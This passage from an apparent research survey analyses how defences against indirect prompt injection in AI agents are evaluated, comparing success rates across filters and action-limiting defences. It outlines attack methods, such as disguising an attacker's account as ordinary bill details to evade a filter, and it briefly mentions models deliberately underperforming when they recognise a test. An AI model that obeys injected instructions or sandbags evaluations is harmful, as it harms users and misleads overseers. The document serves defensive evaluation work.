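GPT-4o-mini is a much better model for testing the defences, because more than half of the attacks succeed against it when it has no defence. The table shows the results for the seven defences that greatly reduced the success of the fixed attack. Benign utility is based on 57 user tasks.

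| Defence on GPT-4o-mini | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard works the same way as ProtectAI, while DataFilter is a language model that removes injected instructions from tool outputs. All three look for text that reads like an instruction. In one case that Ma and colleagues describe, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker wants the money sent to another account. The fixed attack adds an explicit command to the bill, and PIGuard deletes it. The adaptive attack presents the attacker's account as part of the bill's ordinary payment details. PIGuard finds no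 instruction to delete, and the agent pays the attacker.

The four remaining defences limit what the agent can do. Progent checks tool calls against rules, and DRIFT uses a language model to plan the permitted calls and check for departures from the plan. CaMeL and ROPE track where the values in a tool call came from. ROPE, for example, blocks a payment if the account number comes from untrusted content instead of from the user. Rewording the attack doesn't change where the number came from, so adapting the attacks helped little against CaMeL and ROPE. DRIFT was more vulnerable, probably because one of its checks asks a language model whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and a different wording can change the answer.

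An evaluator who used only the fixed attack would have ranked PIGuard (0.0%) above Progent (8.2%). The adaptive attack reverses the order, with PIGuard at 28.0% and Progent at 7.7%. This crossover does not depend on the choice of scale.

The comparison may overstate the robustness of some defences. Progent and DRIFT both rely on a second language model, and to save money Ma and colleagues used a cheaper one during the search than in the final test. An attacker who optimised against the final configuration might do better. ROPE's team also overlaps with AutoDojo's, which is another possible source of bias.

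Some defences left agents able to complete far fewer ordinary tasks. CaMeL was the only defence to stop every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 66.7% to 26.3%. The loss of utility also depends on the benchmark. Progent reduced utility by 3.5 to 10.6 points on AgentDojo, depending on the model, but on AgentDyn it reduced the two tested models' utility from 46.7% and 36.7% to below 7%.

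Results also depended on how much of the task the user specified. Against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the action and all its details. The rate was 31.1% where the agent had to look up details such as an amount, and 54.2% where the user told it to do whatever a document or web page said. The last figure is based on four user tasks, and one AgentDyn environment showed no such pattern. Still, the same attack method could have produced a much higher ASR against PIGuard on a benchmark with more open-ended requests.

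### When adaptive attacks do worse

An attacker who can adapt should never do worse than one who can't, because they can always use the original text. But AutoDojo's search must return new text, even if one of the starting attacks worked better, because Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what the search adds. A real attacker would use whichever text works best on each target, and would succeed at least 58.6% of the time against the undefended GPT-4o-mini, not 52.4%.

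There is also a trade-off between getting past a filter and making the agent follow an instruction. Blunt commands work well on a weakly defended agent, but subtler text is less likely to make it act. When Ma and colleagues gave the optimiser more information about PIGuard, including the classifier's scores and the reason each attempt had failed, the ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. This was largely because the optimiser wrote texts that passed the filter but no longer made the agent follow the instruction.

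The rule against reusing the original attack also affects estimates of how much a defence helps. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with PIGuard, the adaptive attack had an ASR of 4.6%. That is 30 points below the adaptive attack's ASR on the undefended agent (34.7%) and 46 points below the fixed attack's ASR on the same agent (50.4%). The 46-point reduction is closer to what a sensible attacker would experience, because it uses the better attack in each condition.

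Other adaptive attacks did even worse against the undefended agent. Ma and colleagues ran four earlier methods on GPT-4o-mini with the same number of test runs that AutoDojo uses. The best of them succeeded in 23.1% of cases, less than half the rate of the fixed attack. The developers of these methods had used larger budgets, and the two that train an attacking model improved when given their full training. An evaluator who reports an "adaptive" attack should therefore show that it beats a good fixed attack on the undefended agent.

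### Attackers with more resources

Nasr and colleagues asked whether a determined attacker could break a defence at all, so they placed no tight limit on computing power. They chose 12 defences against indirect prompt injection or jailbreaks, most with reported ASRs near zero. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. The options were gradient methods such as GCG, reinforcement learning (which trains a language model to write better attacks), and a search in which a language model keeps modifying the best attempts. They also held an online competition with over 500 participants.

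The ASR exceeded 90% for most of the defences. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks but reached 96% under the search. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two prompt-based defences, spotlighting with delimiters and the sandwich defence, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Knowing about the defence helped the attacker in one case, against MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from a planted instruction. The search reached 76% when the optimiser had no information about MELON and 95% when it had a full description.

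Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in *Adaptive attacks break defenses against indirect prompt injection attacks on LLM agents*. They tested eight defences with four variants of GCG. According to Ma and colleagues, the attacks achieved high success rates fairly consistently. GCG needs access to the model's internals, so evaluators can't run it directly on proprietary models.

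Several defences appear in both larger studies, with very different results:

| Defence | Ma and colleagues, fixed attack | Ma and colleagues, adaptive attack | Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 71% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | over 90% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | over 95% |

The first two columns are for GPT-4o-mini. Nasr and colleagues used different models, gave the search the filters' confidence scores, and had far more computing power, so no single factor explains the gap. But the table shows that a defence's ASR means little unless the attacker and the model are specified. PIGuard's ranges from 0% to 71% depending on both.

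Very strong attacks bring back the floor effect. If two defences both have an ASR above 95%, the results can't show which is better, or whether either would stop a less determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues say that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences and that they did not aim to rank them. They also think filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their results are strong evidence against claims that these defences stop nearly all attacks, but an evaluator who wants to know how much a defence helps needs an attack that leaves room for the ASR to differ.

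None of the 12 defences limits the agent's actions as CaMeL and Progent do. The attacks' high success rates therefore don't contradict the finding that defences which limit actions held up better under AutoDojo, though nobody in these studies attacked that kind of defence with comparable resources.

### Stronger attacks and broken defences

To separate the two effects of adaptation, an evaluator needs the ASR with and without the defence under both kinds of attack. *APEX* (2026) reports all four figures for several defences. It also introduces its own defence, APEX, which works out from the user's request what the agent is allowed to do and checks each action against this before it takes effect. The experiments use DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent and a different adaptive attack for each of three settings. In ASB, the attacker plants instructions in tool outputs, as in AutoDojo; in MCPTox,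 it manipulates tool descriptions; and in SkillInject, it alters skill files, which tell an agent how to do a type of task.

Adaptation raised the ASR of the undefended agent by 45 points on ASB, 22 on MCPTox and 25 on SkillInject. The next table combines some of these results with those for two filters from AutoDojo's tests on GPT-4o-mini. Each cell gives the figure for the fixed attack, then the one for the adaptive attack. The last column is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the defence prevented, calculated from the other two.

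| Benchmark and defence | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, MELON | 41.0% → 86.3% | 12.5% → 29.5% | 70% → 66% |
| ASB, CaMeL | 41.0% → 86.3% | 10.8% → 26.3% | 74% → 70% |
| MCPTox, ClawGuard | 31.9% → 53.9% | 15.6% → 39.6% | 51% → 27% |
| SkillInject, Dynamic Guardian | 22.7% → 47.7% | 6.8% → 34.1% | 70% → 29% |
| AgentDojo, DataFilter | 58.6% → 52.4% | 12.6% → 33.4% | 79% → 36% |
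| AgentDojo, PIGuard | 58.6% → 52.4% | 0.0% → 28.0% | 100% → 47% |

On ASB, the adaptive attack was stronger in general, and MELON remained about as effective against it as against the fixed attack. The ASR doubled without MELON and more than doubled with it, but the share of attacks MELON prevented hardly changed. Its benefit grew from 28.5 to 56.8 percentage points, and MELON also looks better when measured by odds. The stronger attack made the benefit easier to detect. By the formula for two separate groups, an evaluator would need about 34 cases per arm with the fixed attack and fewer than ten with the adaptive one.

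PIGuard shows the opposite pattern. The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the fixed one against the undefended agent, so the rise in the defended ASR from 0% to 28.0% must come from a weakness in PIGuard. DataFilter is similar. ClawGuard filters text and checks tool calls against a list of rules, while Dynamic Guardian keeps skill files away from the agent and has a separate model answer questions about them. These two defences show both effects at once. The baseline ASR rose, but the defended ASR rose by at least as much, and both defences look worse on all three scales. The Dynamic Guardian figures come from only 44 cases.

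The share prevented doesn't perfectly separate the effects, because the search optimised the text separately for each version of the agent. A direct check would be to run the text optimised against the baseline agent, unchanged, on the defended one. If it often succeeds, the attack is stronger in general. If it fails but text optimised against the defended agent succeeds, the search has found a weakness in the defence.

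MELON's good result also applies only to this attacker. The search on ASB may have missed more effective attacks because it ran for at most four rounds and ranked candidates first by whether the agent completed the user's task, then by whether the attack succeeded. With more resources and a description of MELON, Nasr and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 95%.

The same caution applies to the APEX defence, which allowed no successful attacks in the three settings. With 400 cases on ASB and 455 on MCPTox, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate of attacks like these below 1%. For the 44 SkillInject cases, the limit is almost 7%. The undefended agent was far from the ceiling, so these zeros are much better evidence for the defence than a zero on Claude Haiku 4.5 would be. But the defence's developers ran the attacks themselves, as did the developers who tested their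 own image classifiers adaptively.

*APEX* reports smaller increases for the undefended agent on two other benchmarks, of 9 and 19 points. Against one defence there, StackOne, ASR fell from 23.1% to 12.3% after adaptation. StackOne had started to block more tool use of every kind, and the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 78% to 32%.

The researchers also tried AutoDojo on AgentDojo but left out the results because the attack was hardly more successful than the original. Ma and colleagues found the same with this model, whose undefended ASR fell from 22.6% to 16.5%. It makes sense to drop an attack that doesn't make the test harder, but it means the reported increases of 22 to 45 points come from settings where adaptation worked and don't show what it usually achieves.

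### Changing what the attacker wants

An evaluator can also make a test harder by changing the attacker's goal. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) converts ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of indirect prompt injection and distinguishes two types of goal. An added action is something the task doesn't call for, such as sending the user's password to the attacker. A redirected action is one the agent would take anyway, but with different details. If the user asks the agent to request $31 from a friend for dinner, the attacker might make it request $300.

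On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, attacks that redirected an action succeeded more often than attacks that added one. This fits with how some defences work. AgentDojo's tool filter, for example, can't stop an attack that needs only the tools for the user's task, as a redirected action does. A test in which every attack adds an action may therefore put an agent's score closer to the ceiling than a test that includes redirected actions.

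The evidence is limited, however. AppWorld had 36 attacks that redirect an action and 15 that add one, so a single success changes the rate for added actions by about seven percentage points. The two types also come from partly different user tasks. Simple code scored all the redirected actions, while a language model scored some of the added ones. Wang and colleagues also compared planting the text in content the agent needed for the task with planting it in content the agent came across by chance, and found no consistent difference.

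The adaptive attacks succeeded in 44% to 50% of cases overall on three converted benchmarks, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the undefended agent. On AgentDojo, the same model's ASR was 22.6% with the fixed attack and 16.5% with AutoDojo's attack. The higher rates on the converted benchmarks may come from the goals, the tasks, the longer search of up to 12 rounds, or the scoring, which counts a harmful tool call as a success even if the call fails. Newer models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3) were more robust on AppWorld, but each still had an ASR above 20%, so they were also some way from the ceiling.

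### Cost, repeatability and fair comparison

Fixed attacks take few resources to run, anyone can rerun them, and they test every system on the same text. Critics can object that adaptive attacks lack all three advantages.

Cost is now the weakest of these objections, at least for automated attacks. Wang and colleagues spent between $0.32 and $0.39 per attack, or about $66 for all 183, and testing the defences cost more than creating the attacks. Even a short search can be useful. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo reached 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Competitions with hundreds of people are much more expensive, but automated attacks can't fully replace them yet. Nasr and colleagues tested both on the same selection of scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

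Repeatability is a more serious problem. Human attackers will not produce the same attacks twice, which is why Ma and colleagues criticise the work of Nasr and colleagues. Results from automated searches also depend on the optimiser. AutoDojo's attack success rate against PIGuard ranged from 24.9% to 28.0% across three optimisers. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, most optimisers reached at least 50% on AppWorld, but GPT-5.6 Luna reached only 29% because it often refused to write attacks. An evaluator who relied on that model would have overestimated the agent's robustness.

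Luck during the search also inflates the apparent strength of an attack. On AppWorld, 73% of the attacks succeeded at some point during the search, but the final ASR was 50.0%. The two figures don't cover exactly the same cases, and the final test started each task from the beginning instead of replaying the first steps. But a search that keeps any text that worked once will keep some that were just lucky, so the evaluator should run the chosen text again before reporting its success rate.

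Ma and colleagues ran their main tests only once because of the expense, and give no confidence intervals. They say they draw conclusions only from large gaps. PIGuard's jump from 0.0% to 28.0% is large enough to support a conclusion, but the difference between Progent at 7.7% and DRIFT at 6.4% is too small. They have published the texts that AutoDojo found, so others can repeat the final test. However, these texts are now fixed attacks, and a developer can train a filter to recognise them.

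The third objection is that a comparison can't be fair if each system is tested on different text. But identical text can also be unfair. AgentDojo's standard attack is the sort of text PIGuard's classifier learned to recognise, so using it on every defence favours PIGuard. Researchers can define an ASR by a search method and a budget instead of a particular text. Two systems are then comparable if the same method had the same chance to adapt to each, which requires rules for giving both equal effort.

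Equal effort doesn't guarantee equally good attacks, because a method may suit one defence better than another. AutoDojo mostly rewrites text, so it suits filters that react to wording but is a poor match for defences that check where a value came from. A low ASR under an adaptive attack can therefore mean that the defence is strong or that the method tried the wrong kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation can never prove a defence is robust, and can only fail to break it after trying as hard as possible.

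## Low attack success without resistance

An ASR near zero can have causes other than resistance, however hard the attacker tries. An attack can fail in at least six ways. Only the first is resistance, in which the agent reads the planted instruction and declines to follow it. An evaluator can often tell how an attack failed from the trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent read, wrote and did.

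| What happened | What the trace shows | Effect on a test of a defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declined | It read the injection, took no step towards the attacker's goal and carried on with the user's task | The low ASR is real |
| It never reached the injection | The injected text never appears in the agent's input | The defence has less to prevent, and one that makes the agent worse at finding things looks good |
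| It tried and failed | Steps towards the attacker's goal, then errors or wrong details | Unskilled agents look safer than skilled ones |
| It stopped acting | Few or no tool calls, and an unfinished user task | The defence gets credit for inactivity |
| The run crashed | Error messages or empty replies | The version that crashes more looks safer |
| It recognised a test | Its reasoning may mention a test, if the evaluator can see it | The result may not hold in real use |

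### Agents that try and fail

WASP, a 2025 benchmark of attacks on web agents, separately records whether an agent left the user's task to start on the attacker's goal and whether it completed that goal. Among the models tested, which are now old, OpenAI's o1 started on the attacker's goal in up to 86% of cases and completed it in 17%. One agent built on GPT-4o-mini never completed the attacker's goal, so its ASR was zero, even though it started on that goal in 54% of cases.

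*ceLLMate* (2025) reports similar results from a rerun of WASP, with an attack success rate below 17% for o1 and below 7% for four other models. It attributes the low rates to fixed attacks that are too weak for modern models. WASP's two scores suggest that, for these models at least, the agents' lack of skill was a large part of the explanation. The attacks often diverted the agent, but it then made mistakes while pursuing the attacker's multi-step goal.

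The same gap appears in later tests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an undefended agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B tried to follow the instructions in malicious pop-ups in 98.8% of runs but succeeded in only 35.1%. An evaluator who saw only the second figure would think the agent ignored most of the attacks. Warnings in the prompt barely changed either figure.

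In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop with mouse and keyboard, on 864 attack cases. Every agent attempted the attacker's goal more often than it achieved it, and the highest attempt rate was 92.5%. They warn that more skilled agents could succeed in more of these attempts. In tests that required the agent to find its own way to the injection, attacks succeeded in 83% of cases against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% against Opus 4.6, which has stronger built-in defences. These results fit the warning, although the newer models differ from the older ones in ways other than skill.

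Suppose an agent starts on the attacker's goal in 40% of cases and completes it in 25% of those, which gives an ASR of 10%. If the next version is just as easy to divert but completes the goal in 90% of those cases, its ASR is 36%. A developer who compared only the ASRs would wrongly conclude that the new version was easier to divert.

### Agents that never read the injection

In early trials, Liao and colleagues found that GPT-4o often failed to reach the page with the injection, so they added a setting in which prepared actions take the agent straight to that page. This setting measures how the agent responds to an injection, but not any protection it gets from rarely coming across one.

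Skilled agents can also miss an injection because their task doesn't require them to read it. One WASP task asks the agent to post a given comment on an issue (a problem report on a software project), and the injection is in the issue's description. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces this task with one where the right comment depends on what the description contains, so the agent has to read it.

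Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, compared the two situations with newer agents. On 42 tasks adapted from WASP, which an agent can solve without reading the injection, the ASR was 4.8% for an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B and 7.1% for one built on GPT-5.6 Luna. On 65 tasks adapted from RedTeamCUA, where the injection is mixed in with information the agent needs, the ASR was 46.2% and 38.5%. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the low rates, since the agents completed 82% and 98% of the user tasks in the first set. The two sets also differ in the attackers' goals and the wording of the attacks, so whether the agent must read the injection may explain only part of the gap.

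The choice of tasks also affects what a test can show about a defence. Seip and colleagues' defence, SA-CUA, masks untrusted parts of the screen before the model that plans and acts can see them. It reduced the ASR to zero on both sets. On the first set, it stopped only two attacks that had succeeded without it on one agent, and three on the other. These are too few for a significant result in McNemar's test, which requires at least six even when the defence is perfect. On the second set, it stopped 30 and 25, both above that minimum.

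SA-CUA works by keeping the injection away from the planning model, so low exposure can be real protection. The evaluator has to check that the agent still completes user tasks. With SA-CUA, the two agents completed 86.2% and 81.5% of the user tasks in the second set, compared with 95.4% and 98.5% without it.

If an agent reads the injection in only half of the cases, the ASR is half of what it would be if the agent always read it. The drop in percentage points that a defence can produce is also halved, but the share of otherwise successful attacks that the defence prevents stays the same, as long as the defence doesn't change how often the agent reads the injection.

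### Agents that stop acting or drop the text

A defence can also lower the ASR by making the agent do less overall. On Agent Security Bench, up to 69% of the attacks that a defence appeared to stop ended without any tool call. In an extreme case, an independent researcher trained Mistral Nemo to prefer responses that avoided the attacker's tool. Its measured resistance rose by 82 percentage points, but its tool calls on 89 prompts without an injection fell from 65 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B passed the same check after similar training. In 73 of the 90 cases where it resisted an attack, it called the tool that the user's task required, which is good evidence that it had ignored the injection and continued with the task.

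A less obvious failure occurs when the agent finishes the task but silently leaves out the text that contains the injection. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called SecFid to detect this. In one example, the user asks for a list of all universities mentioned in a document, and the planted sentence asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that follows the injection answers "California". One that treats the sentence as ordinary text includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores the sentence entirely lists only the other universities. An ordinary injection test would give the last two models the same score.

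Security is the share of cases in which the model did not obey the planted sentence, and fidelity is the share in which it did not drop it. Hermon and colleagues measured both in 252 scenarios where the sentence arrives in a tool's output:

| Model | Fidelity | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.0% | 72.2% |
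| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 31.7% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 37.3% | 94.0% |

The first three models are all at the ceiling for security, but their fidelity differs by up to 19 points. SecAlign training made both Llama models much more secure and lowered their fidelity by 12 and 4 points. The Llama models dropped more than half of the planted sentences even without SecAlign, so most of the lost text was not due to the training.

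Two defences can also reach similar ASRs in different ways. On SecFid's 1,168 text tasks, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed 49.1% of the planted sentences without a defence, 0.7% with SecAlign and 1.9% with another defence, DefensiveTokens. Hermon and colleagues looked only at the cases where the undefended model had obeyed. With SecAlign, the model processed the sentence as ordinary text in 54.0% of these cases and dropped it in 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, the shares were 26.8% and 60.3%.

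Dropping suspicious text is sometimes the right choice. Let *C*ₛ be the harm from obeying a malicious passage and *C*_f the harm from losing a harmless one. Hermon and colleagues show that a system that must either keep or drop a passage should drop it if the probability that it is malicious exceeds *C*_f / (*C*_f + *C*ₛ). If obeying a malicious passage is 99 times as harmful as losing a harmless one, as it might be for an agent that makes payments, the threshold is 1%. For a translation service, losing a harmless sentence may be the worse mistake, which would put the threshold above 50%.

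### Runs that fail for technical reasons

Bounite and Iklassov found four runs on Agent Security Bench in which a server rejected every request. These runs are easy to spot in the log, but it is harder to notice when the model replies but can't make sense of its input.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible case from a public competition in which 839 participants sent malicious emails to a simulated email assistant. One defence, a form of spotlighting, replaced the spaces in untrusted text with a random string and told the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. When the assistant used this defence and had about ten emails to read, almost every attack on the version built on the small model Phi-3 failed. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't process the altered text properly. They consider GPT-4o-mini a more realistic test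 of spotlighting because it remained useful. An evaluator can check for this problem by giving the agent ordinary tasks in the same format, with no injection.

### Agents that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would in real use, which would make its ASR too low. It might instead go along with an attack because nothing real is at stake, which would make its ASR too high. How much either effect changes the results of injection tests is an open question, and the related research concerns other behaviour.

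*Propensity Inference* (2026) examines whether models' reasoning mentions that they are being tested, and how changes to the test environment affect this. It covers only models whose reasoning was consistently accessible, which is a serious limit because many developers hide the reasoning or show only a summary. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that specially optimised prompts can greatly increase a model's awareness of being tested and lead it to underperform deliberately. An effect on injection tests is therefore plausible, but this result does not show how large it would be in an ordinary benchmark.

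Some benchmarks contain obvious hints that the agent is being tested. WASP's default title for a malicious issue mentions a thief, and *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* replaces it with titles that match the content. Seip and colleagues removed web addresses that pointed to the local machine. An evaluator could measure the effect of such hints by running the same attacks with and without them and comparing the ASRs. The two runs should differ only in hints about the test itself, because an agent that notices a suspicious instruction and ignores it is behaving correctly.

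### Scoring each stage

An evaluator can separate several of these causes by recording how far each attack gets. Three stages are enough for most purposes: the agent reads the injection (exposure), takes a first step that serves the attacker's goal and not the user's (the first compliant step), and completes the attacker's goal. The ASR is the product of the rates at which attacks reach each stage, with each later rate measured only among attacks that reached the previous stage.

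Suppose an evaluator runs 200 attack cases on a baseline agent and on the same agent with each of three defences:

| | Baseline | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Agent reads the injection | 160 | 160 | 40 | 160 |
| First compliant step | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Attacker's goal completed | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ASR | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

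The baseline ASR is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10%. Each of the three defences cuts it to 2.5%, but only Defence 1 makes the agent less likely to obey an injection it has read, lowering that rate from 50% to 12.5%. With Defence 2, the agent obeys as often as before but reads far fewer injections. This is an improvement if the defence masks untrusted text, but a fault if the agent has become worse at navigating. With Defence 3, the agent also obeys as often as before but fails more often to complete the injected task. This is fine if the defence blocks the final, harmful action, but it offers little lasting protection if the agent has just become less capable.

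Measuring earlier stages can also make an improvement easier to detect. Under the formula for two separate groups, detecting a fall in ASR from 10% to 2.5% takes about 160 cases per arm. With Defence 1, the share of cases with a first compliant step falls from 40% to 10%, and detecting that fall takes only about 29 cases per arm. However, earlier stages are harder to score reliably. Program code can check whether money left an account, but benchmarks usually need a language model to judge whether the agent was trying to send it, and that model makes mistakes.

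Rates that exclude cases in which the agent never read the injection can also be misleading. If a defended agent reaches the injection only in the easiest tasks, its rate covers different cases from the baseline's, so the two are not comparable. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting counts for all 200 cases at every stage, as in the table, or by starting both versions at the injection.

LLMail-Inject scored attacks in stages. In the first phase of the competition, participants made about 371,000 submissions. The assistant retrieved the malicious email in 362,000 of them, and 180,000 of those got past the defences undetected. Of those 180,000, the assistant called the email tool in 7,200, used the right address in 6,100 and sent the right content in 3,000, so under 1% of all submissions achieved everything the attacker wanted.

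The assistant obeyed more often than that figure alone suggests. Abdelnabi and colleagues also recorded what it did with the 183,000 attacks that the defences detected. It called the tool in 34,000 of them, or 19%, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. In a real product, the detectors would have blocked those 34,000 attacks, so much of the protection came from detection and not from the model. Attacks blunt enough to make the assistant act were also easier to detect, which resembles the trade-off Ma and colleagues found with PIGuard. Because the totals mix two models and several defences, and many submissions were early drafts, the totals describe this competition better than they describe either model.

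### Positive controls

A positive control is a case in which a working test must give a positive result. If the test fails to do so, its negative results elsewhere can't be trusted. Laboratories routinely use positive controls, such as a sample known to contain the virus being tested for.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, introduced a control of this kind for attacks on image classifiers. An attack may change each picture only within a fixed limit, and if it finds no change that fools the classifier, either the classifier is robust or the attack is too weak. To find out which, they plant a weakness that a good attack must find:

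1. They keep all of the defended classifier except its last layer, which turns the features it has detected into a label.
2. They make many slightly altered copies of one picture. Some are well inside the permitted limit and others are exactly on it.
3. They train a new last layer to give the first group one label and the second group another, and continue only if it separates them perfectly. A permitted change that flips the label now certainly exists.
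4. They run the original attack on this modified classifier. If it finds no such change, it is too weak to support any claim about the real defence.

Zimmermann and colleagues also try random changes, because a weakness that random guessing can find would make the test too easy. Evaluations failed for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11 with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks also broke the other two. A failed control shows only that the evaluation gave no good reason to trust the defence, not that the defence is weak.

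Tests of agents need several controls because they can go wrong in several places. One control checks the environment and the scoring. *ceLLMate* uses 12 scripts that directly carry out the attackers' goals on WASP's copy of GitLab, a site for software projects. The scripts imitate a very strong attacker, but they could also show whether each goal is achievable and whether the scoring program detects when it is achieved.

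Another control checks whether the agent can perform the attacker's action by having the user request it. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) describes such a check for injections that asked an agent to create a file. When the user had authorised the request, the agent carried it out in 131 of 144 runs, so it was able to create the file. In eight of the other 13 runs, the injection imitated a system message, and the agent described it as a disguised instruction or a typical injection. The traces also showed that the agent opened the injected content in every run of the main experiment, so no attack there failed for lack of exposure.

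An evaluator can check the attacks by running them on an agent known to be weak, or on a copy of the tested agent whose system prompt tells it to obey instructions in documents. An attack that fails even on these agents is probably broken. For an adaptive attack on a defence that restricts tool calls, the closest equivalent of Zimmermann and colleagues' test would be to remove one of the defence's rules and see whether the attack's search finds the gap.

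Passing these controls is only a minimum requirement. AgentDojo's standard attack often works on GPT-4o-mini but is far too weak to test a defence on Claude Haiku 4.5.

### When a near-zero rate is good news

Sometimes an ASR near zero does reflect resistance. The evidence for this is traces in which the agent read the injection, took no step towards the attacker's goal and completed the user's task. Controls are also needed to show that the same attacks can succeed and that the agent is capable of carrying them out. The test must also include enough cases to put a useful upper limit on the true ASR.

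Seip and colleagues report a small result that meets several of these conditions. They selected ten tasks they considered hard and ran them on two Claude models with Anthropic's standard safety classifiers switched on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten user tasks, so inactivity, crashes and a general lack of skill are unlikely explanations. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two of the attacks, both phishing emails from an address that resembled a colleague's, so at least those two could work. The results reflect the combined effect of the model and the classifiers. With only ten cases, the true ASR for attacks like these could be as high as 26%, and Seip and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to Opus 5.

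An attack success rate of zero can also be accurate for the attacks tested but not hold for others. On earlier agent benchmarks, attacks had succeeded less than 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign and at most 0.2% of the time against GPT-5. Abdelnabi and colleagues then replayed attacks from their competition on models that had not taken part. SecAlign made the unauthorised tool call in 32.0% of cases and GPT-5 in 22.8%, although nobody had adapted the attacks to either model. The replay used a looser standard than the competition, counting any such call as a success, but the models had clearly not become resistant to injections in general.

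## Success rates over many attempts in competitions and developers' tests

Repeating an attack often takes little effort, since it may only require another email, so many evaluators allow several tries per case. In the example of Agent A, twenty tries were enough to bring the result down to the floor. Raising the number of tries allowed, called the attempt budget, can even move an agent from the ceiling to the floor.

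### How the attempt budget moves the result

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a defence halves an attack's chance of success per try, from 1% to 0.5%. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for two separate groups of cases, with 80% power.

| Tries per case | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Drop in percentage points | Cases per arm |
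|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 4,670 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 4.7 | 480 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% | 24.0 | 64 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.7 | 1,200 |

The defence has little visible effect with one try, when the agent is close to the ceiling, or with 1,000 tries, when it is close to the floor. The attacker's success rate drops by the most percentage points at about 138 tries, from 75% without the defence to 50% with it.

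A larger budget of tries per attack case reduces the number of cases an evaluator needs, but barely reduces the total number of tries. An evaluator who stops each case at the first success makes about 9,300 tries in total with a budget of one, and about 9,100 with a budget of 100. The larger budget is still useful because writing a new case usually takes far more work than rerunning an old one.

### Why repeated tries are not independent

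The formula assumes that every case is equally easy to attack and that the attacker learns nothing from one try to the next, and both assumptions are usually false.

If attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the cases and never in the other half, the ASR for a single try is 1%. After 100 tries the ASR is 43%, compared with 63% if every case had a 1% chance per try. It can never rise above 50%, however many tries are made.

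Suppose an evaluator tests two defences on this agent. Defence 1 halves an attack's chance of success per try in every vulnerable case. Defence 2 makes half of the vulnerable cases safe and leaves the rest unchanged.

| | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.0% | 43% | 50% |
| Defence 1 | 0.5% | 32% | 50% |
| Defence 2 | 0.5% | 22% | 25% |

The defences look identical after a single try, but after 1,000 tries Defence 1 looks useless while Defence 2 still halves the ASR. A company whose attackers rarely get a second chance could choose either, while one that faces persistent attackers should choose Defence 2. Unlike a figure for any one budget, a curve that shows the ASR at several budgets lets both companies decide.

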